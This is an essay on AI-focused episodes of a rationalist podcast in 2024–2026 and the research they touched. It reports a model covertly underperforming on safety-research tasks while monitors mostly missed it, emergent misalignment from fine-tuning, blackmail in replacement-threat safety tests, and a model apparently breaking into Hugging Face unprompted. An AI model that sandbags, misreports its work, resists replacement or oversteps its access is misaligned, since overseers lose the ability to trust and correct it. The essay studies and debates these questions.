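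The episode discussed new work on the inner workings of models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, which limits what researchers can learn by explaining neurons one at a time, as OpenAI had tried. For *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic's researchers recorded the activity in a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and trained a second network to rebuild it from a large dictionary of patterns, called features. The second network could use only a few features at once, on average fewer than 300 of up to 34 million, which pushed each feature toward a single meaning.

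Many of the features made sense to people. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English text, Japanese text and photographs. When the researchers held that feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude claimed to be the bridge. They also found features for flattery, deception and security holes in code, and turning these up changed what Claude did.

Optimists can find this encouraging. In Yudkowsky's story of the burning building, the machine fails because it has no information about what the man wants beyond the words of his wish. Claude clearly has concepts like honesty and harm, learned from human writing, and researchers can find and adjust them. Training then only has to direct the model toward concepts it already has, which is much easier than writing down every human value.

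The argument is weak where it moves from having a concept to caring about it, since a good con artist understands honesty very well. The researchers warned that finding a deception feature didn't prove that Claude was deceiving anyone, and by the same reasoning a feature for honesty doesn't prove that Claude is honest. Their dictionary of features was also incomplete, so not finding a sinister feature would not have been reassuring.

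Later work on fine-tuning has produced evidence for both sides. In an 80,000 Hours interview conducted by Qureshi, the researcher Owain Evans discussed "emergent misalignment". In the best-known experiment, Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. Qureshi reports Evans's guess that models mostly act through a character like this, with no separate alien mind underneath. That is good news if training reliably produces a good character. But Evans also found that common fixes made the models look almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, and that the bad behavior often returned when a question resembled the original training.

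*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) is harder to reconcile with the episode's title. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16% on matched tasks framed as research into making AI more capable. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work. The drop coincided with ethical doubts on the model's part, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. OpenAI said an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors.

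So the model may have absorbed something like human scruples, as the optimists expected, and still misled the people it was working for. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap also grew during reinforcement learning. Freeman and the hosts were asking in 2024 what happens by default, and the default has since changed, because reinforcement learning played a much smaller part in training the models they had then.

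## 2025 and 2026: AI risk, AI minds and AI politics

AI was the main subject of one numbered episode in 2024 and of at least seven in 2025. The table counts an episode if its title or show notes present AI, its risks or its politics as the main subject. Three episodes are borderline, so the strict count excludes them and the generous count includes them. Episode 204 included fifteen minutes on OpenAI's board, 239 was about a startup that applies AI to reviewing research, and 263 was about whether competition preserves human values.

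| Period | Numbered episodes | Strict count | Generous count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 26 | 1 (4%) | 2 (8%) |
| 2025 | 24 | 7 (29%) | 8 (33%) |
| January to May 2026 | 11 | 3 (27%) | 4 (36%) |

The share of episodes about AI rose sharply in 2025 on either count, even though two of that year's episodes are halves of one conversation. Whether the share rose again in 2026 depends on a single episode. Other rationalist outlets shifted to AI far more completely. In August, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *Monthly Roundup #45* that almost every post since the previous roundup had been about AI, and he planned to return to housing, fertility and dating.

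The Sequences reading group stopped during the same period. It was still running in summer 2024, when the hosts read "Brain Breakthrough! It's Made of Neurons!", but by the second half of 2025 the show notes listed it as "on hiatus, returning soon". In early 2026 this changed to "returning someday", and later in the year to "maybe returning someday". The segment had sometimes taken more than half an hour of an episode, so its end left more room for current events, though the hosts don't attribute the hiatus to AI in the notes.

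### Living with a high P(doom)

Two episodes in summer 2025 covered the personal side of extinction risk. Episode 240 was about living well with a high P(doom). In episode 241, on 9 July, the hosts talked to Liron Shapira of Doom Debates. The notes recommended his most-watched debate, with the exercise scientist Mike Israetel.

A high P(doom) changes a person's plans less than one might expect. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% has reason to value retirement savings about half as much, but a person who spends everything will be broke if the catastrophe doesn't happen. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, Shapira gives that 50% figure and a 10% chance of "foom", a sudden runaway jump in an AI's abilities. If both numbers cover the same period, slower disasters must account for at least 40 of the 50 percentage points. Shapira is also optimistic about technology in the short term,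 which fits those numbers better than it fits the usual picture of a doomer.

Some critics think people shouldn't state such numbers at all. In Doom Debates' *Is P(Doom) Meaningful*, Shapira debated this with Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, who host the podcast Increments and follow the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper held that knowledge grows when people propose bold explanations and try to refute them, and that accumulating evidence doesn't make a theory more probable. On this view, someone who gives a P(doom) of 50% is expressing a mood rather than measuring anything, and it is more useful to examine the explanation behind the number.

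A Bayesian can reply that people have to act anyway, and that anyone who decides whether to work on AI safety is implicitly betting on some odds. Forecasters can check their record by seeing whether the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. That works well for elections and other questions that come up often, but it gives little support to anyone's estimate of the chance of human extinction. P(doom) is still useful for showing how much two people disagree, provided they then discuss why.

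### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Max Harms gave a much more definite view in episode 249. The Bayesian Conspiracy (2025) announced the episode on LessWrong and thanked Harms for helping to start the Denver rationalist group about a decade earlier. Harms now works at MIRI. About half the conversation was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares.

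The book's argument starts with training, in which engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model's behavior scores well, instead of writing its aims directly. Many different sets of aims could produce the same scores. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to natural selection, which favored humans who ate energy-rich food, yet humans went on to invent calorie-free sweeteners. They think an AI much smarter than people would pursue whatever odd aims it had acquired, use the Earth's resources for them and prevent anyone from interfering. Engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody would survive to learn from this one. They therefore want an international halt.

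An obvious weakness of the comparison with evolution is that AI companies inspect their results and try again after noticing a problem, which natural selection never did. Today's models have also learned human concepts from human writing, as the show discussed in its episode on alignment by default. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that all this experience comes from systems too weak to take over, and that the first system strong enough to do so may behave differently. The argument depends on how much engineers can learn from the weaker systems, and they would have more chances to learn if AI abilities increased gradually rather than suddenly.

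Yudkowsky and Soares hold a minority position. *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* (2026) contrasts them with "almost everyone who works on or studies LLMs". Many in that larger group are still worried, some about AI scheming against its makers and others at least as much about terrorists or dictators using it.

Harms was also promoting a novel, *Red Heart*, about a secret Chinese AI project, and the episode ends with five minutes of the audiobook. One of the novel's themes is corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. In essays published in 2024, Harms proposed making this an AI's only goal. Small errors should then be survivable, because an AI that is mostly corrigible will help its makers find and fix the rest. An AI trained to promote human welfare might instead defend a slightly wrong idea of welfare. But a perfectly corrigible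 AI would serve whoever controls it, including a dictator.

The guests on these episodes tend to be alarmed about AI. Shapira and Harms both think extinction is a serious possibility, and neither speaks for the researchers who expect improved versions of current methods to work. The show's more optimistic AI guests mostly came on to discuss using AI. The founder of SymbyAI talked about improving science in episode 239, and David Youssef, the "AI Bloomer" of 2023, returned for a sixteen-minute Bayes Blast about making songs with Claude and a music generator.

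### AI welfare

Two days after Shapira's episode, the hosts released a bonus episode in which Larissa Schiavo described hosting a storytelling event in San Francisco's Dolores Park. Four AI agents in a project called AI Village had recruited her to host it. She also described dealing with the agents and the story they wrote.

Later in 2025, episode 245 covered Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems have wellbeing and whether people owe them moral consideration. Its founder, Robert Long, doesn't claim that AI systems are conscious. The argument is that several serious theories tie consciousness to features a computer could have, and nobody has settled which theory is right. AI companies may soon run enormous numbers of these systems, so even a modest chance that they can suffer justifies some research and some cheap precautions.

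Asking AI models what they feel is a poor way to find out. Rodriguez, who interviewed Long for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, reports that Claude sometimes describes loneliness between conversations. Long takes such statements seriously but wonders, "Do you really, though?" A model trained on human writing would probably describe loneliness whether or not it felt any, so the description is weak evidence that it feels lonely.

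Evidence from inside the model may be better. When someone asks Claude what being itself is like, the question activates a pattern associated with pretending to be happy. But the model could have learned that pattern from stories about people hiding their feelings, and may be using it to write a similar story. Listeners to the interview may also want to know that Rodriguez is a close friend of Long's and sits on the Eleos board, as 80,000 Hours disclosed.

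The strongest objection is that AI only imitates people. *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI* describes a version of it from a debate among Catholic philosophers. Brian Cutter suggested that if humans have immaterial souls, a sufficiently human-like machine might be suited to receive one. Bálint Békefi replied that engineers know how they built these systems, so mimicry explains the resemblance better. Mimicry is a good reason to discount what a chatbot reports about its feelings, but it doesn't show that the chatbot has none, because a system could imitate people and also have experiences.

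Anthropic has tried a few of the easy precautions. When it retired the model Claude Opus 3 in early 2026, it kept the model available to paying users and gave it a newsletter, after the model expressed interest in having somewhere to write. The hosts linked to news of the retirement in their notes that week.

### "The Void"

Matt Freeman joined the hosts for episodes 246 and 247 to discuss an essay by the pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist. The first part, *The Void, with Matt Freeman, part 1*, runs 89 minutes, and its notes quote the essay's central question: "When you talk to ChatGPT, who or what are you talking to?" The notes also link to "The Measure of a Man", a *Star Trek* episode in which a court decides whether an android is property, and to an earlier conversation among the same three people about "Simulators", an essay that treats a language model as something that can play any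 character.

Nostalgebraist's answer begins with a model trained only to predict text. To continue a letter well, the model has to infer what kind of person wrote it, including what that person knows and wants. In 2021 Anthropic researchers wrote sample conversations between a human and a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant, and had a model continue them. No such assistant existed at the time, so the model was predicting what a science-fiction character the researchers had made up would say next.

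Companies then trained models to play this character all the time, but the sketch gave it only good manners and a job. Unlike a letter writer, the assistant had no past or motives to explain why it talked as it did. The "void" of the title is this missing background. Nostalgebraist argues that models fill it with whatever they have read about AI, including transcripts of earlier chatbots and decades of stories in which machines turn on their makers. People who write about AI betrayal in order to prevent it may be adding to this material.

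The essay is especially critical of safety tests that put a model in a contrived plot, such as one where it finds compromising emails about the engineer who is about to replace it. The model may recognize a stock thriller and write the expected ending. That could make the test a poor guide to ordinary behavior, but blackmail does the same damage whether the character means it or commits it because the plot seems to call for it. A model with access to real email could easily encounter a similar situation.

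An experiment has since supported the idea that writing about AI affects how AI behaves. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained models from scratch on different mixtures of text. Adding many documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about badly behaved AI made them worse. The models were small by current standards. The essay's account of the character is also less complete than it was, because companies now write long descriptions of how their assistants should think and reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting results whether or not they suit the character.

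### Washington and the Pentagon

On 5 March 2025 the hosts discussed Milton Friedman's view that real policy change comes in a crisis, and that what governments then do depends on which ideas are already available. The show notes don't mention AI, but the theory gives people a reason to draft AI laws that have no chance of passing yet. Three days later the podcast released a five-minute Bayes Blast urging listeners to send the White House their comments on its AI plan before the deadline.

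Later that month, in episode 233, Dave Kasten explained how the US government was discussing AI. The Bayesian Conspiracy described this as "a rather inspiring and hopeful take". Kasten was hopeful that politicians could deal with the danger, but he took it seriously, as other guests had. The notes link to *A Narrow Path*, a plan he co-wrote that would prohibit the development of superintelligence for twenty years.

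A year later, The Bayesian Conspiracy covered a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in episode 257, *Pentagon Comes For Claude*, described in the show notes as reliving "the last 48 hours". According to the notes, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for "autonomous kill-bots", Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon retaliated. A statement by Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, is described in the notes as "unhinged lunacy", but the notes also include links to it and to statements by Donald Trump and Anthropic so listeners could compare them.

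The summary is right about the refusal and the retaliation but simplifies the Pentagon's demand. Anthropic's contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses, and its spokesman denied any interest in the two forbidden ones. The immediate question was whether a supplier could set limits beyond the law. Anthropic's strong reply on surveillance was that the government can legally buy a great deal of data about Americans, which AI can assemble into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Its objection on weapons was narrower. It thought current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human, but left open that later ones might be good enough.

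In late February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth labeled the company a supply-chain risk, a measure meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. In March, in the first ruling on the dispute, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably illegal punishment for Anthropic's public criticism. That finding supported the hosts' use of the word "retaliates." In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while the case went on.

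The notes also link to "We Will Not Be Divided", an open letter in which employees of Google and OpenAI asked their companies to refuse the same demands. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement respected the same two limits. Critics replied that the wording relied too much on existing law, and OpenAI added more explicit language on surveillance a few days later. The employees may have helped bring about that change, but they didn't prevent the deal. Competition makes this kind of solidarity difficult, because a company that refuses a customer leaves the business to its rivals.

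Anthropic had just weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it must take before it trains or releases more powerful models, and had dropped a promise to stop if its safeguards fell behind. The hosts linked to a comment on the policy.

### If 2028 is quiet

Episode 259 discussed a post that urged people to relax if 2028 arrives and no doom is imminent. Whether that is good advice depends on when a person expected trouble. Suppose someone's P(doom) is 50%, and that a safe future would certainly look calm in 2028. If a share *s* of the dangerous futures would show clear signs by then, a calm 2028 should lower the estimate to:

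P(doom | calm) = 0.5 × (1 − *s*) / (1 − 0.5 × *s*)

If no signs appear, someone who started at 50% and expected signs in 90% of the dangerous futures should drop to 9%, while someone who expected them in only 10% should drop to 47% and has little reason to relax. People who made confident short-term predictions should therefore change their minds a lot, and it would be fair to remind them of those predictions in 2028.

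Many forecasts are more cautious than their reputation suggests. In a post discussed on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, a forecaster gave a 25% chance that by 2027 AI would be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In the forecaster's central scenario, which had a 50% chance, AI would actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years later. A skeptical reader challenged the forecaster to bet at 3 to 1 that employment would soon begin to fall. Those odds match the 25% chance, but multiplying the two probabilities gives 12.5% for the whole sequence, or 7 to 1 against. If 2027 passes without such an AI, that will be the outcome the forecaster considered three times as likely.

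In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, made a much bolder prediction in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. If they are right, 2028 won't feel quiet, though very capable AI wouldn't necessarily mean doom. A year in which such systems existed and behaved well would be much better news than one in which progress stalled.

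### Violence and competition

Episode 260 dealt with how much error people should tolerate in predictions of doom, and with the rejection of violence. Someone who truly believes AI will kill everyone still has reasons not to attack the people building it, although critics sometimes say such a person would. Other people would continue the work, the public would turn against the cause, and the attacker might be wrong about the danger.

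Yudkowsky's proposal that governments should be willing to bomb an illegal data center often comes up here. He was writing about states enforcing an international agreement, which is different from a private person attacking a company, although a bombing could also kill people and start a war. The hosts returned to the subject in episode 267, spending three minutes on the essay "Against Stochastic Terrorism". Stochastic terrorism is speech that makes violence by some unknown listener more likely without calling for it.

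Episode 263 discussed whether competition preserves human values. The pessimistic answer comes from Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch", which uses the name of an ancient god for competition that leaves everyone worse off. A passage quoted in *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner’s Dilemmas* describes how one competitor gains an edge by giving up something that everybody values. The others must then do the same or be outcompeted, so in the end nobody has an advantage and everyone has lost the thing they valued.

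An optimist can answer that humans got their values from competition. Love, loyalty and curiosity survived because people who had them did well, and a business that cheats its customers often loses them. The speed of competition also matters. If a careful firm and a careless rival start at the same size and grow 10% and 11% a year, the rival needs about 77 years to become twice as large as the careful firm, which leaves plenty of time to pass a law. If the rival grows 30% a year, it needs just over four years.

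Advanced AI weakens both parts of the optimist's answer. Loyalty and curiosity helped people compete with other people, but they may not help in an economy where machines do most of the work. Software can copy itself and improve much faster than a species or a firm, which leaves lawmakers less time to respond.

The discussion of dangerous AI became less hypothetical in summer 2026. The notes to the episode *HuggingFace Hack & Effective Altruism Funding Flood* describe a new OpenAI model "independently" committing a cybercrime against Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and call the incident a world first. "Independently" could mean that nobody told the model to break in or, far more alarmingly, that it had formed some aim of its own. The hosts spent 19 minutes on the incident, between 29 minutes of listener feedback and 20 minutes on charity.
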